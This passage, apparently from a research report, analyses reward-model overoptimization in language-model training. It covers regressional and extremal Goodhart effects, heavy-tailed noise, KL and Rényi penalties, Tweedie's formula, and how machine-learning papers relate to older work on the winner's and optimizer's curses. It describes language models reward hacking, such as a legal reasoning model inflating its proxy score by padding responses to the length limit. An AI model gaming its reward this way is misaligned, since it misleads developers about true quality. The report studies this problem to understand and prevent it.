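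Another check is to swap the gold and proxy models. Accuracy stays the same because it only measures how often the two models agree. If their scores were jointly normal, the share of the possible improvement achieved would also stay the same. Wen and colleagues found no obvious symmetry of this kind, and PPO gave more extreme values than best-of-n. These reward models were trained on labels with random errors, but the errors in their scores didn't behave like independent normal noise.

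### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold scores, but they couldn't find a clean law for it. The law that Aouad and colleagues proposed in September 2026, in which the peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, is now the best account of this. It comes with a limit on how much any method can improve the gold reward:

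$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt. The limit assumes that gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ.

The part with K applies even to someone who knows every gold reward. It equals σ√2·d, which is the normal model's line with r = 1. The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about the quality of any others. Of the 2M responses, only about 2pM are possible answers to the prompt, so nobody can expect to do better than the best of that many normal draws. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the divergence in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller divergence wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

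In this theory, the gold reward stops improving because the reward model contains too little information, which is much closer to noise than to extremal Goodhart. But the theory doesn't predict that the gold reward will then fall. The proxy used to show that the limit is nearly attainable is the posterior mean, which is right on average for whichever response it favors. Allowing more divergence when optimizing this proxy therefore can't lower the expected gold reward. So the law helps explain the height of the peak but not the decline after it.

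Noisy labels didn't change the pattern much. Aouad and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with random preferences, which changed 33.6 percent of the labels, and the law still explained about 95 to 96 percent of the variation in the peaks. Their theory predicts the same kind of growth with noisy labels once there are enough comparisons for the errors to average out.

They imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring responses among 8,192 samples from the original language model, without training the model itself. Their reward models therefore never scored responses from a model that had changed during training, the kind of responses on which Wolf and colleagues saw the gold reward collapse.

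### Telling noise from distribution shift

A flat gold reward isn't enough to tell the two apart. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 during reinforcement learning. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The responses also grew until they reached the length limit, which is a large shift in the kind of response the model wrote. But if length was unrelated to quality from the start, it was also noise with a reliability ratio near zero, and the normal model predicts a flat gold reward then too.

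A fall in the gold reward doesn't settle the question either, because the noise may be larger for some responses than for others. Gui and colleagues prove that if the noise is normally distributed but its variance depends on the true reward, best-of-n with a very large n ends up choosing responses from the quality level with the noisiest scores. If those responses are bad, the result is worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where the gold reward fell, the proxy still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly. If the noise were equal for all responses, a proxy that accurate would achieve about 86 percent of the possible improvement. This fits the first half of Gao and colleagues' conclusion, that the noise might break the lemma's assumptions.

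To see how common such falls are, Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models on five tasks where a program can check the answers, so the goal was actual correctness rather than another model's score. In 59 of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on one programming task. There, correctness peaked at n = 2 with one reward model and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, any selection reduced correctness, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. The tests stopped at n = 32, so they can't rule out a fall at the much larger n that Gao and colleagues used.

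In another experiment, Gui and colleagues varied the reward model's input. They took 500 math problems with 256 answers each and had the same reward model score each answer with the original question, with a masked question, with a shuffled question, and with no question.

| What the reward model saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Correctness lost by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 points, could be chance |
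| Masked question and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 points, could be chance |
| Shuffled question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 points, could be chance |
| Answer alone | 58% | 4 | 6.0 points |

Missing information wasn't enough to cause the fall, because masking the question didn't cause one. Shuffling made the reward model almost as inaccurate as removing the question did, but it didn't cause a clear fall either. The answer-only version also changed the chat format, so the reward model had to score an unfamiliar kind of input. Gui and colleagues consider this an important possible cause, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same change led to no clear fall on a second set of math problems.

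## What changes when the noise has heavy tails

Gao and colleagues' lemma covers noise that is normally distributed or stays within a narrow band, where very large errors are so rare that they hardly matter. When such errors are more common, independent noise can make strong selection useless, even if every option is equally noisy.

### Light and heavy tails

The tails of a distribution are the parts far from its centre. With standard normal noise, fewer than 1 percent of the errors above 4 are above 5, and the share is even smaller for thresholds further out. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but more than half of its values above 4 are above 5, and 86 percent of its values above 20 are above 21.

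Noise Z is heavy-tailed if its tail eventually becomes thicker than any exponential curve, so that

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{\lambda x}\,\Pr(Z > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0$$

The t distribution meets this definition, and financial returns are a well-known practical example. Normal and bounded noise are light-tailed.

If two independent normal errors have a very large sum, each probably contributed about half of it, whereas if the errors are heavy-tailed, one of them probably contributed nearly all of it.

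### When selection stops working

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a proxy that is the sum of the goal G and independent noise Z. It examines how the average goal value of the accepted options changes as the minimum acceptable proxy value, t, rises. The results for this case first appeared in 2023 forum posts, which presented them as results about regressional Goodhart.

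If the noise has heavy enough tails, the benefit of selecting disappears:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[G \mid G+Z \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[G]$$

This requires the goal to have a finite mean and the noise to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. Noise is subexponential if, for large x, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single error is. The goal's tail must also be lighter than the noise's by more than a factor of t. Formally, for some p > 1, the ratio $t^p \Pr(G>t)/\Pr(Z>t)$ must go to zero.

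The proof splits the possible goal values into four ranges. In the range around zero, the noise has to make up nearly all of t. The noise's tail is so flat near t that an error of t is almost as likely as an error of t − 5, so a high score barely favors a goal value of 5 over a goal value of 0. The other three ranges are very low goal values, moderately high values that need moderately large errors, and values near t or above, all of which are too unlikely to matter. The goal's tail has to be so much lighter because a goal value near t adds about t to the average whenever it occurs.

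With light enough noise, the opposite happens. If Pr(Z > t + 1)/Pr(Z > t) goes to zero as t rises, and the goal has a finite mean but no upper limit, the average goal value of the accepted options grows without limit. This is because, for any number c, an option with a goal below c needs an error at least one unit larger than an option with a goal above c + 1 does. When t is high, the larger error is far rarer, so nearly all the accepted options have goals above c. Demski and Garrabrant's noise of plus or minus 10 meets this condition. In their example, the expected goal value dips at some scores, but extremely high scores still predict extremely high goals.

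The Laplace distribution, whose tails are exactly exponential, falls between the cases the two theorems cover. Gui and colleagues analyze it for goals with an upper limit. Under strong selection, the goal value approaches its maximum with normal noise, returns to the average with t-distributed noise, and levels off between the two with Laplace noise.

Independent noise can't push the expected result below the average, however heavy its tails. For any fixed error, a cutoff on the score is equivalent to a cutoff on the goal, which can't lower the average. The "catastrophe" is therefore that selection achieves nothing. Independent noise also can't explain Gui and colleagues' worst programming results, where picking the highest-scoring answers was worse than picking at random.

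### What a score of 20 predicts

Suppose again that applicants' abilities have a standard normal distribution. The table gives the expected ability for each test score with three kinds of noise. The normal and Laplace noise have variance 1, and the Student-t noise has 3 degrees of freedom.

| Score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
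| 5 | 2.50 | 1.41 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

With Student-t noise, expected ability peaks at about 1, at scores a little above 3. An applicant who scores 20 probably has near-average ability and a very large test error.

The last column follows from the slope of the noise's log density. If f is the noise density and the score m is large, then for ordinary abilities g

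$$f(m-g) \approx f(m)\,e^{s(m)\,g}, \qquad s(m) = -\frac{f'(m)}{f(m)}$$

Multiplying a standard normal density by $e^{sg}$ moves its mean from 0 to s, so the expected ability is about s(m). For Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, s(m) is 4m/(3 + m²), or roughly 4/m when m is large. For Laplace noise, s is constant, so the expected ability levels off at 1.41. For normal noise, s grows with m, so the approximation fails, and the exact expected ability is m/2.

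The main problem with the Student-t noise is its heavy tails rather than its larger variance of 3. With normal noise of the same variance, a score of 20 would still predict an ability of 5. The top scorer among 100 applicants would have an average ability of 1.25 with that normal noise and about 0.7 with the Student-t noise. For the top scorer among a million, the averages would be 2.4 and 0.03.

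The outcome depends on the goal's tails as well as the noise's. If ability had the same t distribution as the noise, the m/2 formula would hold again, by symmetry. But almost nobody with a high score would have an ability near m/2. Someone who scored 20, for example, would probably have an ability near either 20 or 0, with equal odds.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who use a KL penalty hope that the reward model is accurate near the starting model. Kwa and colleagues' main theorem shows that this can fail if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed. For any target reward, however high, and any limit on divergence from the starting model, however small, some model has an average reward above the target and a divergence below the limit.

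Such a model gives extremely high-scoring responses slightly more often. Choose a high cutoff t and raise the share of responses above it to c/t. Each of them scores more than t, so the average reward rises by at least about c. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,\Pr(M>t)}$$

With heavy tails the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to nothing as the cutoff rises.

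With the same Student-t noise and a cutoff of one million, the starting model exceeds the cutoff about once in 10¹⁸ responses. If the new model exceeds it once in 10,000, its average reward rises by about 150, with a divergence of only 0.003. If the reward were normal with the same variance, its average could rise by at most 0.16 at that divergence. The average goal value hardly changes, because 9,999 responses in 10,000 are as good as before and the other one scores high because of noise.

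This theorem doesn't require the noise to be independent of the goal. If the goal is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can't change the goal's average much, however the goal and the noise are related. But the theorem depends on the reward's units. Taking the exponential of a normally distributed reward makes it heavy-tailed, so the theorem applies, yet best-of-n would still choose the same responses.

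The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a model. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, which could allow performance on the goal to improve too. They are more worried about developers who cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it near a target. A bounded reward would prevent the problem, but it can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent would stop distinguishing between a large loss and a ruinous one.

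For light-tailed, independent noise, they prove a reassuring counterpart: the average goal value grows without limit as β goes to zero. The best model under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by $e^{M/\beta}$, which is $e^{G/\beta}$ times $e^{Z/\beta}$. Since the two factors are independent, the goal's distribution changes exactly as it would without noise, and a standard normal goal averages 1/β. The noise still increases the divergence needed for this change. The argument requires $e^{Z/\beta}$ to have a finite average, which their definition of light tails doesn't quite guarantee. With Laplace noise of variance 1, for example, no best model exists once β is 0.71 or less.

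*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. One version of the Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL takes the average of the logarithms, so a single response that becomes vastly more likely dominates the total. In the example with the cutoff of one million, the KL divergence is 0.003 but this Rényi divergence is about 23. The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the reward can rise for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

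### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the scores from two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model.

They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and calculated the Hill estimator, which measures how far the highest values spread beyond a cutoff. If a tail follows a power law, the estimate levels off as the cutoff rises. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for the Llama texts did too, and their Hill estimate never levelled off. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The Llama texts are the better guide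 because training doesn't start from a model that writes random tokens.

Sampling gives little information about extremely rare responses, so they also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model had almost no chance of writing it. Using it 1 percent of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Keeping only Llama's best-scoring responses would raise the reward far more at the same divergence.

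These results make heavy-tailed noise look unlikely in those two models. If the score is light-tailed, the noise can be heavy-tailed only if the goal cancels it out, which can't happen when the goal and the noise are independent. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and mildly heavy tails are hard to detect. In simulations, Gui and colleagues found that t-distributed noise with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom always made best-of-n performance decline by n = 512. With 30 degrees of freedom, performance was still improving at n = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually declines in that case too.

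Light-tailed noise alone would not explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on the goal, so that responses with large errors also tended to be bad. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. The slight downward bend in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n proxy scores is evidence against this, since heavy tails would have made the scores rise sharply.

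Noise that depends on the goal value can undermine selection even when the tails are light. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the goal value is standard normal, and the noise is normal with variance 4 when the goal value is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. If every option had noise of variance 4, a score of m would predict a goal value of m/5. Removing the noise from the best options makes selection worse, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from options with goal values below 1. Kwa and colleagues say the expected goal value approaches 0 as the score grows. The limit should be 1, because a high score still favors the better options among the noisy ones, but in either case the expected value levels off.

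Two papers from 2026 discuss heavy-tailed rewards without updating these measurements. Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails in reward-model scores, although Kwa and colleagues mostly found evidence against them. In their own controlled experiments, Zhang and colleagues made the rewards heavy-tailed on purpose. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) apply the Hill estimator to real rewards, prompt by prompt, and use the result to decide how cautiously to select. But they first rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, and by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score close to the maximum. This differs from the earlier sense, in which a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail.

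### Outliers in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians had studied the same conditional expectation decades earlier to learn how far a single extreme measurement should change an estimate. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces the question to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and Dennis Lindley in 1968. Lindley suggested that heavy-tailed distributions would make conclusions less sensitive to outliers than normal distributions do.

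Philip Dawid's 1973 paper "Posterior expectations for large observations" gives conditions for this. An unknown quantity has a prior distribution and is observed with error. If the error's distribution is heavy-tailed enough compared with the prior, the posterior distribution approaches the prior as the observation moves towards infinity, as if nobody had made the observation. Anthony O'Hagan gave conditions in 1979 that are easier to check. In the hiring example, the unknown quantity is ability, the observation is a test score, and the prior is the distribution of ability among applicants.

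Dawid and O'Hagan welcomed this because it meant a statistical model could reject an outlier automatically. It is a problem for anyone who chooses the option with the highest score, because that option is the outlier.

*Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) comes even closer to the later theorem. It proves outlier rejection for errors with a subexponential density, essentially the class of noise that Kwa and colleagues use, provided the prior's density becomes negligible compared with the error's. It considers an exact score, whereas Kwa and colleagues consider every score above a cutoff. It also shows that the whole distribution returns to the prior, but the average may not return with it, because a tiny chance of an enormous goal value can keep the average high. The newer theorem's stricter condition on the goal's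 tail rules this out.

Andrade and O'Hagan, extending an idea O'Hagan published in 1990, call the power at which a density's tail falls its credence. The 4 in 4/m is a credence, and a t distribution with d degrees of freedom has a credence of d + 1. When two sources of information conflict, the estimate follows the one with the lighter tail.

They also cover a case the newer theorem omits, in which the error multiplies the unknown quantity instead of adding to it. An extreme observation then still affects the estimate. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and the score is the goal times the absolute value of the Student-t noise. An extremely high score makes a goal of 2 eight times as likely as a goal of 1, so the expected goal rises from 1.5 to about 1.9 and stays there.

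This research is still active. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) reviewed it in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* and found that the theory didn't yet cover models as complex as those in routine use. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) covers linear regression. So statisticians already had most of the result about selecting on a heavy-tailed proxy. Their work on outlier rejection doesn't include the KL theorem, which concerns changing the probabilities of many responses at once under a limit on the total change.

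### Whether regressional Goodhart is benign

Garrabrant's view that regressional Goodhart is by far the most benign category is fair for the normal model, but his definition allows any noise distribution. With the Student-t noise above, his advice to take the highest score also fails, because applicants who score 3 are on average five times as able as those who score 20.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. Heavy-tailed noise also fits this definition better than their own example with normal noise, because a high enough score then predicts almost nothing about the true value.

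The claim that alignment renamed an old effect still holds when the noise has heavy tails, though more old names are involved. Smith and Winkler's theorem remains true for unbiased estimates, but it doesn't establish whether the chosen option is any good. A reader would have had to look for an answer in the literature on outlier rejection, which was about measurements that nobody had selected.

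## Whether machine-learning authors cited the older work or derived it again

People who know an older result often cite it, so reference lists can suggest whether machine-learning researchers knew the work on regression to the mean, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse. The table covers six papers that discuss the effect or something close to it, including two not mentioned earlier in this report. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on slightly wrong rewards in small simulated environments. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyze best-of-n sampling and two variants of it.

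| Paper | Year | Name for the effect | Older work cited on the effect | Is the formula derived again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 2022 | Regressional Goodhart | None | In part: they call the normal case standard and prove the bounded case |
| Karwowski and colleagues | 2023 | Goodharting | None | No: they give a geometric explanation instead |
| Wen and colleagues | 2024 | Regressional Goodhart | None | No: they take it from Gao and colleagues |
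| Khalaf and colleagues | 2025 | Winner's curse | Capen, Clapp and Campbell; Bazerman and Samuelson; Cox and Isaac; Thaler | No: they prove a different theorem |
| Bastani and colleagues | 2025 | Winner's curse | Capen, Clapp and Campbell; Thaler; Harrison and March; Smith and Winkler | No: they study a different trade-off |
| Hu and Tang | 2026 | Winner's curse, optimizer's curse, regressional Goodhart | Lush; Harrison and March; Smith and Winkler; Efron; others | They adapt it and say that it is standard |

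The three papers that use only a Goodhart name cite none of the older work on the effect, while the three that use the term "winner's curse" all cite some. This difference is partly to be expected, since anyone who uses that term has already come across the older idea. The sample is small and chosen by hand, and two of the six papers have "winner's curse" in their titles, so the even split can't show how the field as a whole divides.

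Other papers on reward models use neither name. In a 2023 paper on combining several reward models, Coste and colleagues call the problem overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues, in a paper on the same idea, call it reward hacking. A search for either term would be unlikely to turn up articles in decision analysis journals.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

Machine-learning researchers encountered this effect long before anyone trained a reward model for a chatbot. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. To update the estimate for one action, it takes the reward just received and adds a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, times the highest estimate among the actions available next. Because the update uses the highest estimate, noise in the estimates tends to push it upward.

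In 1993 Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz worked out how large this push can be. Suppose that n next actions are equally good and that the error in each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. The largest of n such errors averages ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), so the update is too high on average by

$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With four actions and γ = 0.9, the expected overestimate is 0.54ε. This calculation matches Smith and Winkler's example of equally good options, except that it includes a discount factor and uses uniform noise instead of normal noise. It was published 13 years before their paper.

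In Q-learning, unlike in a single auction, the inflated estimate also goes into the next update and inflates another estimate. If every step adds a new error of the same size, the overestimate builds up to 1/(1 − γ) times its original size, or ten times when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Hado van Hasselt's "Double Q-learning" (2010) proposed a remedy for the overestimate. The agent learns two sets of estimates from different experience, then uses one to choose the next action and the other to value it. This is the second-proxy correction that Garrabrant recommended seven years later. It doesn't address the shortfall, because the agent may still choose a worse action.

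Van Hasselt noted that economists and decision analysts had already discussed the bias, cited Smith and Winkler, and related it to the winner's curse in auctions. So a machine-learning paper had made the connection seven years before Garrabrant's taxonomy and twelve years before Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The effect then entered Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, whose 2018 edition calls it maximization bias. Karwowski and colleagues cite that edition for one of their test environments, in which an agent has to walk along a cliff without falling off. The cliff is Example 6.6, and Example 6.7 illustrates maximization bias. Karwowski and colleagues may well have known the effect and seen no reason to mention it, so a missing citation is weak evidence of ignorance.

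### What Gao and colleagues cited

Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording of Goodhart's law to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, published a year before the Strathern paper usually credited with it, and many of the law's key ideas to Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975. For regressional Goodhart, they cite only Manheim and Garrabrant, whose own source on selecting for noise was Lewis's blog post. Their reference list includes none of the works on auctions or decision analysis.

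The paper presents the normal case as a routine result, not a discovery. After the variances and covariances, a single sentence notes that the result follows from standard properties of normal distributions. Few people would cite a source for that, or for the formula for a variance. But the paper doesn't mention that other fields had studied what this result means for someone who picks the highest score.

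One item in their reference list, Campbell's "Reforms as Experiments", does discuss regression to the mean. It is about how governments can tell whether a reform has worked, and one of the pitfalls it lists is the regression artifact, an apparent change that comes from picking people or places for their extreme scores.

Campbell's main example is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. The state had 324 traffic deaths in 1955 and began the crackdown at the end of that year. In 1956 there were 284 deaths, and the governor credited the policy with saving 40 lives. But the state had acted because 1955 was so bad, and a better year is likely to follow an exceptionally bad one whatever the police do. Campbell's cynical advice to officials who need a success was to introduce the reform in the worst year and the worst place.

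The death toll is a proxy for how dangerous the roads are, and the state acted when the toll was extreme. Gao and colleagues cite Campbell for the ideas behind Goodhart's law, though the usual statement of Campbell's law comes from a paper he wrote after the 1969 one. The passage in the 1969 paper closest to Gao and colleagues' lemma is probably the one on regression artifacts.

### Tweedie's formula

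The second half of the lemma, on bounded noise, has a full proof. Its key step closely resembles a formula that the statistician Herbert Robbins published in 1956 and credited to Maurice Tweedie. Here the goal G and the noise Z both have mean zero, $f_G$ is the density of goal values, and $f_M$ is the density of proxy scores.

| | Step in the 2022 proof | Tweedie's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Expected goal at a score of c | $c + \mathrm{Var}(Z)\,\dfrac{f_G'(c)}{f_G(c)}$ | $c + \mathrm{Var}(Z)\,\dfrac{f_M'(c)}{f_M(c)}$ |
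| Accuracy | Approximate, for very small noise | Exact |
| Noise | Within a narrow band | Normal, of any size |
| Goal | Normal | Any distribution |
| Density needed | Goal values, which are hard to observe | Proxy scores, which are easy to collect |

Tweedie's formula takes only a few lines to prove. If φ is the density of the normal noise, then

$$f_M(c) = \int f_G(g)\,\varphi(c-g)\,dg$$

The slope of φ at z is −zφ(z)/Var(Z). Differentiating both sides therefore gives

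$$f_M'(c) = \int f_G(g)\,\frac{g-c}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\varphi(c-g)\,dg = f_M(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=c]-c}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

and solving for the expected goal gives the formula.

The two versions nearly agree when the noise is small, because the scores then have almost the same distribution as the goal values. With a normal goal of variance 1 and normal noise of variance 0.25, Tweedie's formula gives the correct answer, 0.8c, and the approximate step gives 0.75c. If the noise also has variance 1, Tweedie's formula gives 0.5c and the approximate step gives 0. The last line of the 2022 proof recovers the familiar formula by replacing 1 − Var(Z)/Var(G) with the reliability ratio, which is legitimate for very small noise because the two expressions are then nearly equal.

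Tweedie's formula would have let Gao and colleagues drop the assumption of small noise. They assumed that the goal was normal, so we can swap the roles of goal and noise, use the formula to find the expected noise, and subtract that from the score. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=c] = -\mathrm{Var}(G)\,\frac{f_M'(c)}{f_M(c)}$$

This is exact for independent noise of any shape or size. It means the expected goal falls as the score rises wherever the logarithm of $f_M$ curves upward, and rises with the score wherever the logarithm curves downward.

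Several earlier examples follow from this rule. With Demski and Garrabrant's noise of plus or minus 10, the logarithm curves upward between the two humps of scores. With Student-t noise, it curves upward far out in the tail. With Laplace noise, it approaches a straight line, so the expected goal levels off.

The rule can also be applied using only proxy scores. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n scores seemed to have a thin tail, and the logarithm of a thin-tailed density usually curves downward. If gold rewards were close to normally distributed, that shape is some evidence that independent noise, even if large, didn't cause the fall in gold reward. The evidence is limited because gold rewards aren't exactly normal and the scores were averaged over many prompts.

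The statistician Bradley Efron had already used the formula for this kind of problem in "Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias" (2011). He uses it to correct the highest of a large number of estimates, which are probably too high. Hu and Tang cite Efron's paper, but Gao and colleagues don't.

### The formula gets a new source

By 2024 researchers were citing Gao and colleagues for the formula. Wen and colleagues needed the case of normal distributions to work out how a reward model's accuracy should relate to overoptimization, and they presented it as a result from Gao and colleagues' 2022 paper, which had called that half of the lemma standard. Wen and colleagues describe regressional Goodhart as the most fundamental and unavoidable kind of Goodhart effect, and cite only the taxonomy for it.

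They were willing to use old statistics. They cite Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons, and they tried a rank correlation that the statistician Sourav Chatterjee proposed in 2020. Unlike those two methods, the formula for the expected value of one normal variable given another has no name or obvious paper to cite, so people tend to credit whichever paper they learned it from.

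The cost to Wen and colleagues was small, because the curve they computed numerically was still correct.

### Goodharting as geometry

Karwowski and colleagues use "Goodharting" to mean that the true reward first rises and then falls as an agent optimizes a proxy harder. They found it in 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments on simulated grids, trees and random networks of states.

They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a second reward drawn at random. Apart from its scale, each proxy is the goal plus an independent error, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model. But their explanation for the fall does not involve luck.

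A policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of them, so for each reward function, expected reward increases fastest in one direction. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides.

If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction raises both rewards at first. Eventually it reaches a flat side and has to turn and move along it. The proxy keeps rising, but the true reward may now fall. A fall is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is larger. It also becomes more likely as the agent optimizes harder, because each turn takes it further from the proxy's original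 direction.

The older literature would have added little to this account. Smith and Winkler's theorem concerns how much the chosen option's value is overestimated, while Karwowski and colleagues wanted to know when its true value starts to fall. In their setup, the errors are also closely related across options, because a single random reward determines the error for every policy. They do cite a 2023 paper by Christopher Hennessy and Goodhart himself on what happens to Goodhart's law when a machine-learning model evaluates someone's actions.

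### A winner's curse that isn't about overestimation

Khalaf and colleagues draw on the auction literature. Besides the works already described here, they cite Thaler's book on economic anomalies and a 1984 paper by James Cox and Mark Isaac. They cite neither Smith and Winkler nor Manheim and Garrabrant.

They correctly describe the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner overestimates an item's value and so pays too much. But they then use the name for a different effect, in which the true reward of a language model's best-of-n response rises with n and later collapses.

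The classical effect doesn't imply a collapse. If more companies bid for a tract, the highest estimate tends to be further above the truth, but the amount of oil stays the same. The winner's profit can collapse because the price depends on the bids. Nobody pays the reward model's score for a response, so the comparison fails on this point. The optimizer's curse would have been a closer match, since it involves one chooser and no price.

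Their mathematics has no way to express an overestimate. They first turn every proxy score into a percentile, so that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. This doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. But a percentile isn't in the same units as the true reward, so it can't be too high or too low. If $r(u)$ is the true reward at percentile u, the average result of best-of-n is

$$R(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

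Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four cases by looking at whether r rises or falls at each end:

| True reward near the lowest scores | True reward near the highest scores | Their name for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls | Rises | Reward grokking |
| Falls | Falls | Immediate decline |

In the normal model, a higher score always predicts a higher goal value, so this textbook case of selecting on noise belongs in the first row, under monotonic improvement. The paper instead uses "winner's curse" for the second row.

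They call their main theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it only states that R has at most one turning point. It is supposed to hold for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, but it fails for some of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1 percent, and 0 everywhere else. R is then 0.40 for n = 1, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.07 for n = 30 and 0.99 for n = 5,000, so it has two turning points.

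The proof misapplies a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin that limits how often an average of this kind can change sign. It requires the function being averaged to stay fixed, but the function in the proof changes with n. The conclusion is still correct if the true reward rises up to some percentile and falls after it, which may be common in practice. The error could matter for the tuning method, which looks for one value of n where the true reward stops improving.

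One of their experiments contains no noise. They had a language model write 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy for most of them. For the responses with the highest proxy scores, they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. As n increased, the true reward from best-of-n sampling first rose and then fell. In Garrabrant's taxonomy, this is extremal Goodhart.

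In a more realistic experiment, they trained reward models with 44 million parameters on comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, in some cases with 25 percent label noise. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell. This pattern could involve noise, distribution shift or both.

The taxonomy's vocabulary might have helped them keep the two problems apart, though *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* used it and still mixed them up.

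### Papers that connect the names

Bastani and colleagues treat the older names as names for one failure and cite sources for each. Two of the three authors work at the Wharton School, a business school, so this literature was probably easy for them to find. Their own mathematics addresses a different problem, the trade-off between choosing a policy with a large expected benefit and choosing one whose benefit will pass a statistical test.

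Hu and Tang, who work at Meta and Microsoft, connect the most fields. Besides work on animal breeding and decision analysis, they cite Bayesian statistics and research on A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that does better. A 2018 paper by Minyong Lee and Milan Shen had already discussed the winner's curse in A/B tests, which arises because the changes a company launches tend to be those whose benefits it has overestimated.

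Hu and Tang's list of related work also shows that machine-learning researchers had often run into similar problems. Those who tune algorithms automatically call one of them over-tuning. Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot wrote in 2010 about selection bias in choosing between models, and others studied the effects of reusing the same test data. Hu and Tang also draw a comparison with population genetics. They compare the case they call regressional Goodhart, in which a system keeps accepting slightly harmful changes because it can't measure the harm, with Tomoko Ohta's 1973 work on slightly harmful mutations that spread through a population.

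They slightly overstate the match when they call reward-model overoptimization "the corresponding phenomenon", because the normal noise in their model can't explain the later fall in gold reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) is a survey written for statisticians, so it would be a good place to point out the connection with regression to the mean. It translates the vocabulary of language-model training into statistical terms, calling a prompt a covariate, a reward model a latent scoring function, and the KL penalty a form of regularization. The list has no entry for what happens when training favors responses that the reward model overrates. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that a language model may exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model, and give this as a reason for the KL penalty, but they don't make the connection in that passage.

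## Whether the older corrections change which option is chosen

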